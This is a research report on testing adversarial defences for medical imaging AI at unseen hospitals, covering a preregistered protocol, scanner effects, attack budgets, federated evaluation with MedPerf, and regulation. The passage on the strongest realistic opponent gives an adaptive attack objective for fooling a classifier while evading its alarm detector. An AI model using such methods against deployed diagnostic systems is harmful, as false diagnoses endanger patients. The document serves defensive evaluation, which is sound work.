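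The two collections differ in their patients as well as their equipment. In the preprint of the same title, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) give the average age as 47 in the NIH collection and 61 in CheXpert. About 2% of the NIH images have a label for fluid in the lungs, compared with 27% in CheXpert. The patient mix could account for part of any difference in robust accuracy.

Ghamizi and colleagues attacked chest X-ray models on several datasets. They took 5,120 test images from each dataset and gave every model the same 18 outputs, so that a model trained on one dataset could run on another. They report that conclusions about a model's robustness differ significantly between datasets. But the models trained on a single dataset came ready-made from a public library and had no adversarial training, so the results do not show how well a defence transfers.

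Neither chest X-ray study therefore attacked a defended network on external data. One tested a defence but ran no external attack, and the other ran external attacks only on undefended networks. The missing test would not need new patient data, because Han and colleagues published their code and trained networks, and both X-ray collections are public. Other researchers could attack the networks on images from both collections and calculate the retained gain, although the comparison could not separate scanner effects from differences in patients and labels.

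### Does robustness transfer or degrade?

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen data, while Li and colleagues describe a severe failure to generalise, but the losses they report are similar. With PGD training, robust accuracy fell by 19 points on PACS and 22 on CAMELYON17. In *OODRobustBench*, the average losses for changed images were 18 to 27 points.

The disagreement is mostly about which comparison to make. At the unseen hospital in CAMELYON17, PGD training raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 61%, a large gain and the relevant comparison for a hospital deciding whether to use the defence. But 61% is well below the 83% the same model reached at the source hospitals, and that gap matters to a hospital that wants to know whether it can rely on a vendor's published figure.

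"Robustness transfers" is still too strong as a general rule. On TerraIncognita, PGD training left only 4% accuracy under attack, so the defence failed on either comparison. "Robustness degrades" is a safer rule for adversarial training, since robust accuracy fell in all five of Alhamoud and colleagues' collections and on average in each group of models that Li and colleagues tested. Even this rule has an exception among certificates, where the average radius grew slightly on unseen photographs.

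For medicine, the CAMELYON17 result shows only that adversarial training on lymph node images from four hospitals kept 74% of its benefit at a fifth hospital, against attacks with a budget of 2/255. The test doesn't cover detectors, denoising or averaging over random copies, which depend more directly on settings that developers tune to the source images. It also doesn't cover X-ray, CT, MRI or ultrasound. A vendor who quotes the 74% figure for a CT product would be extrapolating to a different kind of image and different hospitals.

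## How should hospitals, equipment and attacks be chosen for the test?

No published test of a medical defence seems to combine settings frozen in advance, hospitals chosen for their equipment and attacks of equal strength at every site. Researchers have used these methods separately, mostly to study ordinary accuracy. The protocol proposed here combines all three, but nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

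### A proposed protocol

1. State a claim that the results could contradict. For example: under white-box attacks of up to 4/255, the defended model's conditional robust accuracy at each unseen hospital is at most 10 points below its value at the source hospital.
2. Freeze the model, the defence, the program that shrinks and rescales the images, and every threshold. A hash (a short code computed from the files) lets anyone confirm later that nothing has changed.
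3. Register the analysis before anyone has results from an unseen hospital. The registration names the main measure, the attacks and their settings, the rules for excluding images and the plan for a hospital that drops out.
4. Choose hospitals whose equipment and patients differ in known ways.
5. Run the clean test at every hospital, including the source. This is the time to catch faults such as X-rays with black and white reversed. The tester may fix a faulty file conversion but has to report the fix and apply it to every model in the comparison.
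6. Run the attacks with the same settings and computing effort at every hospital, on the defended model and on the models it competes with.
7. Lock these results. Only then may the tester adjust thresholds to local data, as a second arm with its own results.

Registering these choices before the test matters because five attacks with three budgets at three hospitals give 45 results, and at least one of them will probably make the defence look better than it is.

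Step 4 requires a record of the equipment that produced each image. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) compares the manufacturer, machine model, detector type, tube voltage, exposure and pixel spacing of the 100 studies released with those of the 100 held back. The record should also include the software version. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025), Schurz, Solander and colleagues set the alarm thresholds of three AI systems using early mammograms from healthy women and later ones from women with cancer. On a representative set of mammograms, these thresholds raised the false positive rate by 87% to 130%. Schurz and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to differences in machine models and software versions between the two periods.

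The same study shows why the test needs a separate arm for recalibration. Thresholds set on Philips images and used on GE images cut false positives by 39% to 78%, but also cut cancer detection by 13% to 33%. When thresholds set on GE images were used on Philips images, false positives rose by 63% to 442%. The study included no attacks, but a defence with a fixed threshold could fail in the same way. A hospital that uses the product as delivered will get different results from those reported if the tester reports only recalibrated ones, while a sound defence with a badly placed threshold will look worthless if the tester never recalibrates.

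### Separating the scanner from the patients

A new hospital usually brings both new machines and new patients, so a loss of protection could come from either. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to separate the two effects for ordinary accuracy. They trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on 300 chest X-rays from one Fujifilm model at a Spanish hospital and tested it on four sets of 94 images. At a second hospital with the same Fujifilm model, the AUC was 0.098 lower. It fell by another 0.091 on images from that hospital's Carestream machine and by a further 0.146 on images from its GE machine, where the network did no better than guessing.

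The machine model stayed the same for the first drop, so that drop comes from differences in the hospital's patients, labels and working routines. The researchers attribute the second drop to image processing and the third to the response function, which relates the radiation reaching the detector to the pixel value. The third attribution is shaky because the GE machine also processes its images differently and each machine was used on different patients.

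Comparing two hospitals that use the same machine model is a good way to isolate the effect of patients and routines. The match is rarely perfect, since the machines may run different software or settings.

Testing at one hospital with machines from several vendors should isolate the effect of the machine, but only if each machine is used on similar patients. In *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning*, the machines at one hospital belonged to different departments. The model's AUC was lowest on the Samsung images, but radiologists' sensitivity was lowest there too, so those patients may have been harder to diagnose. The ideal site sends patients to whichever X-ray room is free. Elsewhere, the tester has to match patients across machines by age, department and severity of disease.

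The test should vary the type of detector and whether the machine is mobile or fixed, as well as the vendor. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* notes that digital detectors usually give better images than older computed radiography systems at the same dose, and that mobile machines usually produce noisier images than fixed ones because their generators are less powerful. Mobile machines also tend to serve the sickest patients, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of the equipment from that of the patients.

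Tissue slides allow a much cleaner comparison because a laboratory can scan the same slide many times. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut out 480 regions, each with one image per scanner. Nearly all the scanners were clearly distinguishable by colour when the researchers compared each region with its own copy from a reference scanner. When they instead plotted the colours of all the images together, the scanners overlapped so much that a reader might have seen no important difference.

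Ryu and colleagues also trained a model to outline cancer tissue and measured how closely its outlines agreed between two scans of the same region. The Dice score averaged 0.85 over the ten pairs of scanners, but was 0.76 for the worst pair. A defence test could attack all five scans of each region and count the regions where the defence holds for one scanner and fails for another. The test would also need correct labels, because a model that gives the same answer for every image would have perfect agreement between scanners even when that answer is wrong.

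Scanner effects vary a lot between tasks. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and used five large pretrained models to predict a gene mutation. For the same specimen, the standard deviation of a model's raw output across scanners averaged 32% to 45% of the mean. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), models' grades for the same prostate slides agreed closely across three scanners, with scores of 0.87 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both studies used the pretrained model UNI, so the network alone can't explain the difference, although the two papers measured agreement differently.

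Scanning the same slide on several scanners isolates the effect of the scanner and its software. It leaves out differences in staining, slice thickness and patients, so a defence that passes could still fail on another laboratory's slides. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022) describes two useful precautions taken in the MIDOG challenge. The organisers scanned every slide on both the hospital's usual scanner and the assigned one, and used the usual scanner as the reference for selecting regions, to limit scanner bias. They also included both scanners from the training set and new ones in the test set, so that results on the familiar scanners would show how hard the new cases were apart from any change of scanner.

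Testers cannot X-ray patients five times just for a test. MRI is safer to repeat, but the volunteers in travelling-heads datasets are usually healthy, so there is little disease for a model to detect. For X-ray and CT, testers can instead send a phantom, a manufactured test object, to every hospital. The plastic phantom in the CT study by Balli and colleagues contains cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide at two levels of contrast. Because every hospital scans the same object, differences between the images come from the equipment. However, a phantom has no disease for a chest X-ray model to diagnose, so testers can use it to measure how machines change the noise and the visibility of an attack, but not how many diagnoses a defence would save.

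Testers can also reconstruct the same raw CT data in several ways, as Balli and colleagues did. The resulting images differ only in the software used to make them, and the method can be used on patient scans because it doesn't require a second scan. It doesn't test differences in detectors, X-ray tubes or dose, and hospitals seldom keep raw data for long.

### Leave one hospital out, or test outside?

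In leave-one-hospital-out testing, a team with data from six hospitals trains six models, each on five hospitals, and tests each model on the one left out. The CAMELYON17 experiment by Alhamoud and colleagues was one round of this. In a harsher version, the team trains on one hospital and tests on each of the others. Avci and colleagues did this for ordinary accuracy with brain MRI from the three centres of the WMH Challenge, covering all six pairings of training and test centre.

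Leaving out each hospital in turn makes good use of scarce data, but it tests a training method rather than a finished product. The team already knows all six hospitals when it chooses the defence, and it has probably converted all the images with the same software. The six results are also not fully independent, because any two models share four of their five training hospitals. If hospitals in one health system treat the same patients, the team should leave out the whole system.

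A fully external test takes one frozen product to hospitals whose data its developers have never had. It includes each hospital's own file conversion and labelling, which makes the test more realistic but its results harder to interpret. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a classifier trained on NIH chest X-rays on two outside collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The study had to drop hernia, which had no matching label outside, and the CheXpert labels covered only eight of the twelve findings studied. VinDr-CXR has no patient identifiers, so the study treated every image as a separate patient.

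Leave-one-hospital-out testing is better for choosing a defence, and external testing is better for checking a claim about the finished product. Both need enough patients with the disease at every hospital. In the four-centre COVID collection used by Johnny and colleagues, one centre has 39 positive scans and the others have 217 or 218 each. Even if all 39 were in the test, a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

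### Keeping the attacks comparable

As with CT, file conversion can change how much a budget of 4/255 lets an attacker alter a chest X-ray. In *ReXGradient-160K*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) stretched the grey values of each chest X-ray so that the darkest pixel became 0 and the brightest 65,535. After this conversion, a budget of 4/255 corresponds to 63 of the original grey steps if the image spanned 4,000, but 31 if it spanned 2,000. A bright metal marker in the corner could account for the difference in span.

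The tester should therefore use two budgets. The first stays at 4/255 of the model's input range, which allows comparison with published results. The second keeps the physical or visible change constant across machines. The tester can set it at twice the standard deviation of each machine's noise, measured on a uniform phantom. If that standard deviation is 2 grey levels on one machine and 4 on another, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 4 levels on the first and 8 on the second. Or the tester can show radiologists pairs of original and altered images and ask them to pick the altered one. The budget for each machine is then the largest at which they pick correctly no more than, say, 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

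Bit depth and resizing can change an attack's strength without anyone noticing. Rounding to 256 grey levels moves a pixel by up to half a level, which is an eighth of the limit if the attack may change each pixel by 4 levels, but half of the limit if it may change each pixel by only 1. The tester should save each attacked image in the hospital's format and reload it before counting the result.

Resizing has a stronger effect. If software shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 to 512 pixels in width and height by simple averaging, each pixel the model receives is the average of 16 original ones. Random noise on the original pixels loses three quarters of its strength. An attacker who takes the shrinking into account can change all 16 pixels in the same direction, and under a limit on each pixel the change keeps its full strength. An ℓ2 limit has to be four times as large at full resolution to allow the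 same change to the model's input. The tester has to state where the attacker intervenes and calculate the attack through every later step. Zhang and colleagues shrank their images to a quarter of the original width and height, so a tester using a dataset like theirs can only attack the shrunken files.

The main claim should rest on attacks made afresh at each hospital with full access to the model, because these come closest to the worst case. Carried-over attacks instead test what an attacker can do with material from the source hospital alone. Such an attacker could train a substitute model there and use it to alter the new hospital's images, or prepare one pattern to add to every image. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* cites earlier work suggesting that a single pattern can work on many images.

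An attack developed on one set of images may be weak on another, so a defence that survives it may not have done much. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes an attack generator trained on chest X-rays and used on everyday photographs. With changes limited to 10 grey levels, the attack altered one network's answers on 22% of the photographs, compared with 18% for random noise. With a limit of 32 levels, the figures were 62% and 47%. Moving from X-rays to photographs is a far greater change than moving between hospitals, but the experiment shows why every test should include random noise of the same size as a control.

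The strongest realistic opponent knows the defence and has some local images. Someone who works at the unseen hospital could use a few hundred ordinary scans to learn what the local machines produce and how a detector scores them. Against a model f with a detector that raises an alarm when its score s exceeds a threshold t, this attacker solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ × max(0, s(x + δ) − t) over all δ within the budget

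The first term rewards a wrong diagnosis and the second penalises an alarm. The attacker tries several values of the weight λ. The tester must rerun the attack in the recalibrated arm because t changes.

An attack run with the same settings may not be equally strong at every hospital. To check, the tester can double the number of attack steps at each one. If accuracy drops by more than about a percentage point at any hospital, the attack had not reached full strength there, and the tester should use the higher number of steps at every hospital.

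### What to compare the defence with

Calculating the gain from the defence requires an undefended model for comparison. Comparing the defence with a model trained using ordinary augmentation (random changes to the contrast, colour or noise of training images) shows whether a simpler method would work as well. In the SCORPION experiments, random colour changes raised the average agreement between scanners from 0.85 to 0.87, and adding a penalty for inconsistent answers raised it to 0.90. Based on the photograph results in *OODRobustBench*, augmentation alone will probably do little against deliberate attacks, but this should still be tested for a medical product because the comparison takes little effort.

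A third comparison is training on several hospitals. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, models that estimate breast density did significantly better on images from the manufacturer they were trained on than on others, and a model trained on three manufacturers generalised best. Carloni and colleagues trained models to give similar outputs for the same specimen on different scanners. Training on three types of scanner reduced the variation across all six by 27%, and the improvement levelled off at five. Diversity mattered as well as number, as the pair that appeared most often in the worst combinations was two similar Leica scanners.

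Training on several machines can also lower accuracy at the source hospital. When Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues replaced about a third of their 300 training images with GE images, the AUC on that hospital's Fujifilm images fell by 0.080. The total number of training images should therefore be the same in every arm, as it was in their experiment, so that no model scores higher just because it was trained on more data.

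### A plan for six hospitals

Suppose a company sells a model that detects fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) on chest X-rays and has protected it with adversarial training. All the hospitals and numbers in this plan are invented.

| Hospital | Role | Vendor | Patients | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Source for every arm | 1 | Mostly outpatients | 800 |
| B | Extra source | 2 | Mostly outpatients | 800 |
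| C | Extra source | 1 and 2 | Emergency patients | 800 |
| D | Unseen | 1, same model as A | Older inpatients | 800 |
| E | Unseen | 3 | Outpatients of similar age and health to A's | 800 |
| F | Unseen | 1, 2 and 3 | Mixed, sent to whichever room is free | 2,400 |

Each patient contributes one image, and half the images show fluid. Hospital F supplies 800 images from each vendor. Each hospital or vendor has 400 diseased and 400 healthy patients, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for accuracy in either group.

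| Arm | Training images | Attacked images in training |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30,000 from A | No |
| Ordinary augmentation | 30,000 from A, with random changes in contrast, noise and sharpness | No |
| Defence | 30,000 from A | Yes |
| Several hospitals | 10,000 each from A, B and C | No |
| Several hospitals with defence | 10,000 each from A, B and C | Yes |

The team trains the model in each arm three times to measure how much the results vary by chance, which gives 15 models. One of the three models in the defence arm is the frozen product.

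Each model faces five tests at every hospital: clean images, random noise, a white-box attack at 4/255, a white-box attack with the budget matched to the machine's noise, and an attack from a substitute model trained at A. The unseen hospitals add a sixth, from a substitute trained on 1,000 other local images. The number of results is

- 2,400 source images × 15 models × 5 tests = 180,000
- 4,000 unseen images × 15 models × 6 tests = 360,000

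or 540,000 in all. For the recalibrated arm, the team collects another 200 clean X-rays without fluid for each vendor at D, E and F, 1,000 altogether. It resets each threshold to give the same false alarm rate as at A and repeats the tests at the unseen hospitals, which brings the total to 900,000.

The white-box attacks use most of the computing. If each attack takes 100 steps from each of five random starting points, the 312,000 attacks require 156 million gradient calculations. One graphics processor doing 200 a second would finish in about nine days.

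The company claims that the product's conditional robust accuracy falls by at most 10 points at each unseen hospital. The test confirms this only if the whole 95% interval for the fall lies below 10 points. The margin of error on the difference between two hospitals is about 5 points, so only a measured fall of about 5 points or less would pass.

If protection drops at hospital E and on F's vendor 3 images but holds at D and on F's vendor 1 images, the machine is probably the cause. A drop at D suggests that patients, labels or routines are responsible. Vendor 2 at hospital F is new to the models trained on A alone but familiar to those trained on three hospitals. If the models trained on three hospitals keep their protection on vendor 2 but lose it on vendor 3, developers need to include the right machines, and just adding more hospitals may not help.

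### Where the data could come from

Several public collections could supply parts of this plan. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) uses chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, along with TAIX-Ray, a collection of bedside images from Aachen, Germany, released in April 2026.

| Collection | Contents | Possible use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
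| ReXGradient-160K | 273,004 chest X-rays from 79 US sites | Comparing vendors within and between health systems | Shrunken images; reports instead of ready-made labels |
| NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, PadChest, VinDr-CXR | About 18,000 to 243,000 frontal chest X-rays each | External tests in three countries | Labels don't fully match |
| TAIX-Ray | Bedside chest X-rays from one German hospital | A recent external site | Bedside patients only |
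| CAMELYON17 | Lymph node tissue from five hospitals | Leaving out each hospital in turn | One kind of tissue |
| SCORPION | 480 tissue regions on five scanners | Isolating the scanner | Only 48 slides |
| MIDOG | Tissue slides on familiar and new scanners | Separating new cases from new scanners | Staining and patients may differ too |
| ON-Harmony | Brain MRI of travelling volunteers | Isolating the site's equipment | Few signs of disease to detect |
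| Four-centre COVID CT | About 1,530 chest scans | Leaving out each centre in turn | Few positive scans at one centre |

A public dataset's release date matters if a product builds on a large pretrained model, because that model may have been trained on images from the "unseen" hospital. ReXGradient-160K came out in May 2025, before the pretrained models DINOv3 and MedGemma 1.5. *ReXrank* (2024) uses a private set of 10,000 chest X-ray studies from 67 US sites to rank programs that write radiology reports. This set avoids most of the risk, but it comes from the same supplier as ReXGradient-160K, so it isn't fully external for a model trained on that collection.

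ReXGradient-160K looks like the best public substitute for hospital F. According to *ReXVQA* (2025), equipment from Siemens, Fuji, Samsung, GE and other makers is spread across all of its health systems, so vendors aren't tied to particular hospitals. But that paper counts four health systems, while Zhang and colleagues count three. They also list the institution and manufacturer among the fields supplied with each study, but *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) found both missing or uninformative in its processed subset of about 15,000 studies. Before planning a vendor comparison around this collection, a team should download the original records and count how many studies it can identify from each vendor and institution.

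## Who could run the test without moving patient data, and does any rule require it?

A fully external test needs scans that the hospitals have never released, and privacy law makes them hard to release. The tester must therefore run the model where the scans are stored. The tester must also be independent of the company that sells the defence, because that company profits from a good result.

### What independence requires

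An independent tester has no stake in whether the defence passes or fails. The company may pay for the test if the fee doesn't depend on the outcome, but the tester shouldn't own shares in the company or sell a competing defence. A hospital can also have a stake, for example if it helped to develop the product.

The developer must not have seen the test scans. This rules out most public collections for a final evaluation, because the developer could have tuned a filter or threshold on them.

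The tester also needs control over the attacks, because developers have a poor record of attacking their own defences. When Croce and Hein tested published models with AutoAttack, nearly all had lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The developer should explain how the defence works and may point out mistakes in an attack, but the tester decides which attacks to run and when they are strong enough.

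The last requirement is a duty to publish failures. If a weak defence has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck, a company that commissions five tests has a 67% chance of at least one pass. It could advertise that pass and withhold the other results. Registering every test in advance, with a publication date, prevents this selective reporting.

### How federated evaluation works

MedPerf is an open platform for testing medical AI without moving patient data. More than 20 companies, 20 academic institutions and nine hospitals contributed to it. It uses containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe the process:

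1. A benchmark committee defines the medical task, the patients to include, the labelling method and the measures. It registers three containers: one prepares the data, one holds an example model and one calculates scores.
2. Each hospital labels its scans and runs the first container on them. The container converts the scans to a common format and checks for corrupted data. The hospital then decides whether to register the dataset.
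3. Model owners package their models in the same way as the example and submit them. A trial run shows whether each one is compatible.
4. The hospital downloads a model, reviews it for safety and runs it on the prepared scans. The scoring container compares the model's predictions with the labels.
5. The hospital inspects the file of scores and decides whether to upload it. The platform combines the uploaded scores and releases them under the committee's rules.

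The central server records who ran what but stores no scans or model code. The hospital can disconnect its computer from the network while the model runs, which makes it easier to see what data leaves the hospital.

These rules do more to protect patients than to keep a test independent. The committee can include model owners who want their own product evaluated. Hospitals can withhold their scores, and some benchmarks may let a model owner decide whether to publish results. A committee that tests a defence should exclude its developer, get everyone to agree before the first run that the results will be published, and name any hospital that withholds its scores.

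In an outside comparison of platforms, *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) classes MedPerf as an evaluation-only tool. It also finds that MedPerf cannot fully translate between hospitals' data formats and terms, so each benchmark needs its own data preparation.

### What happened at 32 sites

Two of MedPerf's pilot studies used public datasets, with one participant standing in for each source, so they tested the software more than cooperation between hospitals. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on MRI, was a much harder test. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 round, which used MedPerf to run 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. The test set had 2,625 cases, and 24 of the institutions had supplied no training data.

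The top model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most sites, but it failed badly on some patients, including at sites that had supplied training data. Scores varied much more between sites than between the leading models at any one site. The organisers could not fully explain the failures because they had little information about the patients and scanners.

Getting the software to work everywhere took several weeks of emails, video calls and shared log files. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the usual container software, so the organisers converted the models to another format. Incompatible graphics processors (GPUs) also caused trouble. Five institutions ran only some of the models because of technical problems.

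The reference outlines were not fully reliable either. After the challenge, an organiser inspected the outlines for 1,201 patients whose data the hospitals could share, and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). Excluding these cases did not change the results significantly. Checking only the 20% of cases where a leading model disagreed most with the outline would have caught 54% of the errors, and hospital staff could do this on site. However, correcting outlines only where they disagree with a model favours that model and similar ones.

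The challenge may already have had this kind of bias. The organisers asked hospitals to draw their outlines by correcting the output of earlier brain tumour models, which may have helped competitors whose models had similar designs.

One team in Zenk and colleagues' challenge had trained its model with a method that is related to adversarial training and penalises unstable outputs. The model ranked 27th of 41 on ordinary accuracy. The challenge included no attacks, so it did not show whether the model resisted them any better than the others.

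### Running attacks inside a hospital

MedPerf would need changes before it could test defences under attack, and those described here are only a proposal. Its model container has a single function that takes prepared scans and returns predictions. For a black-box attack, another program would have to call this function repeatedly with altered scans. A white-box attack also needs the gradient, so the model container would need a second function to supply it. A fourth container could hold the attacks.

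A faulty gradient function would make attacks fail and the defence look strong. The tester can check it using only the model's output probabilities. For a random pattern v and a small step h, the following should hold:

[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] ÷ 2h ≈ v · ∇L(x)

The left side measures how fast the loss L changes as the tester adds the pattern to the scan x. The right side is the rate predicted by the gradient ∇L, which is the sum over all pixels of the gradient times the pattern's value. If the two sides often disagree, the gradient function is probably wrong. This check doesn't catch a defence that makes the loss itself almost flat, so the tester should also run an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack.

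Computing power is a bigger obstacle for 3D scans. In FeTS, running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one GPU, or about 75 seconds per model and patient. At that speed, a black-box attack with 500 queries would take more than 10 hours per patient. If calculating a gradient takes three times as long as a prediction, a white-box attack with 100 steps would take about 6 hours per patient, or 26 days for 100 patients. Repeating the white-box attack from five random starting points would take more than four months.

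These estimates are probably too high, because part of the 75 seconds is spent loading and saving files, which an attack need not repeat at every step. But computing gradients takes much more memory than making predictions, so a GPU that can run a product may not have enough memory to attack it. Chest X-rays are far easier, and one GPU could run the 312,000 white-box attacks in the six-hospital plan in about nine days.

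### Protecting the model and catching false results

For a white-box test on site, the developer has to put its model on someone else's computer. A stolen copy would help competitors and give an attacker white-box access to a product that other hospitals use. It could also put the patients whose data trained the model at risk, because attackers can sometimes use a model to reconstruct its training data. In 2023, Karargyris and colleagues listed model protection in MedPerf as still in development.

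One solution is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer sends an encrypted model and releases the key only after verifying that the hardware is running the approved software. Every hospital needs suitable hardware for this. A contract that bans copying and reverse engineering is cheaper, but it offers no technical protection.

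The tester still needs to know how the defence works to design an adaptive attack. A few testers could get full access under a confidentiality agreement, develop the attacks on source data and freeze them in a software container. Hospital staff could then run the attacks without seeing inside the model.

The tester must also consider that a hospital might return false results because of a fault, a conflict of interest or a break-in. Averages are hard to check, so each hospital should report for every scan whether the model was right before and after the attack. Several checks are then possible:

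- Every hospital also attacks the same undefended reference model. If its accuracy falls almost to zero everywhere except at one hospital, the attack has probably failed there.
- The tester mixes in some public scans and compares the hospital's results on them with its own. Dishonest staff might recognise these scans, so this check is better at catching accidents than fraud.
- An auditor visits and repeats the test on a random sample of scans. If 10% of the hospital's results are false, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

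Small discrepancies don't prove fraud. GPUs round numbers differently, and that can change the outcome for a scan close to the decision boundary.

### On site, in an enclave or from pooled data

On-site testing is one of three main options. The second is a secure enclave, a locked computing environment in which approved users can analyse data from several hospitals but take out only checked results. The third is to give the tester copies of the scans with patients' identities removed.

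| | On-site testing | Secure enclave | Pooled de-identified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the scans go | They stay at each hospital | To one controlled computer | To the tester |
| Where the model goes | To every hospital | To the enclave | To the tester |
| Main advantage | Can include hospitals that may not share data | Same hardware for every attack, and auditors can inspect scans and labels | Cheapest, and easy for others to repeat if public |
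| Main drawback | Setup, GPUs and checks at every hospital | A breach could expose several hospitals' patients | Equipment details may be missing, and the developer may have seen the scans |

The model can also stay with its developer during a test. *MedBench v4* (2025) describes a test service for Chinese medical AI models that can send test items to a model on the developer's server. The service keeps the correct answers on its own server, locks the version of each submission and limits how often anyone can submit. These measures protect well against cheating in an ordinary test, but the arrangement suits attack testing less well because the developer's server would receive the hospital's scans, and the submission limit could block a black-box attack that needs hundreds of queries.

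Pooled public data is a sensible place to start, because a defence that fails badly there needs no further testing. Zenk and colleagues similarly recommend that competitions run a smaller test before a multi-site one. An enclave is probably the best place for white-box attacks on 3D scans, since few hospitals have enough spare GPUs. On-site testing can then add hospitals that cannot share data even with an enclave.

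### Containing attacked scans and disclosing failures

An attacked scan is still a patient's scan, so it needs the same privacy protection as the original. It could also cause harm inside the hospital, because the protocol proposed earlier saves attacked images in the hospital's own format. A misdirected file could reach the archive and then a radiologist, or end up in the training data for a later model.

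The test should therefore use copies of the scans on a computer not connected to the archive, and each copy should have a new patient and study number. Staff should put the word "TEST" in each file's header, because printing it on the picture would change the model's input. After the test, they should delete the attacked scans and keep the software, settings and random seeds needed to recreate them.

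If a defence fails, the tester should tell the manufacturer first and set a publication date. Ninety days' notice is common in software security, but fixing a neural network can take longer because the manufacturer may have to retrain and revalidate it. The fix may also need approval from the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changing a device that has premarket approval generally requires a further application, unless the change fits a plan that the FDA has already authorised.

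Hospitals that use the product should learn of the failure before the public does, so they can have a radiologist check every result. The published report should give all the accuracies and describe the type of attack, but leave out any ready-made pattern that works on a product still in use.

### What the rules require

No rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require that a medical AI defence be tested against attacks at more than one hospital.

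*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a version from June 2025, contains the FDA's general security recommendations on device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit before sale. Those documents include threat modelling and evidence of testing, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a security company. The 2023 edition recommended penetration testing, in which experts try to break into the device, and asked manufacturers to state how independent the testers were of the developers. A thorough penetration test could still leave out adversarial examples.

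The guidance isn't binding, but Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is. It covers devices with software that can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after sale, including coordinated disclosure.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. A law firm's summary, Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, lists data poisoning and model theft among the threats in the draft, which also includes evasion. The draft separately recommends validating ordinary performance on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. It does not recommend testing the model against attacks at several hospitals.

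The draft is marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents, and Blue Goat Cyber still described the guidance as a draft in 2026.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, such as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but the article does not prescribe a test of those measures. Article 9 requires testing against metrics defined in advance, and Article 10 requires datasets to reflect the setting in which the system will be used. A regulator could cite these three articles together as grounds for testing a defence at several hospitals, but none of them explicitly requires it. Article 55 does explicitly require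 adversarial testing, but only for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk.

The Act treats medical AI as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as it must for most diagnostic software. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly. The existing Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage information security risks but does not mention adversarial examples.

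The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require manufacturers to validate their software but do not mention adversarial examples. In 2021, the UK regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that training and test data should be independent, including with respect to site. The principles are not binding, and this one concerns ordinary performance. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closer, because it calls on developers to test the security of their models before release and recommends using independent testers.

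| Rule | Status | Attack testing | More than one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Security testing in general | Not specified |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Lists evasion as a threat but sets no specific test | Not specified for attacks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, from August 2028 for medical devices | Requires measures against adversarial examples but sets no specific test | Not specified |
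| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Law | Not specified | Not specified |
| UK code of practice on AI security | Voluntary | Security testing, preferably independent | Not specified |

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues also find that regulators rarely require tests of adversarial robustness, and that privacy laws can make it harder to audit AI systems across institutions. Federated evaluation avoids part of this problem, although hospitals still need legal agreements. Karargyris and colleagues note that data-sharing agreements often take several months and hope standard terms for MedPerf will shorten the process.

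### Is the test worth the cost?

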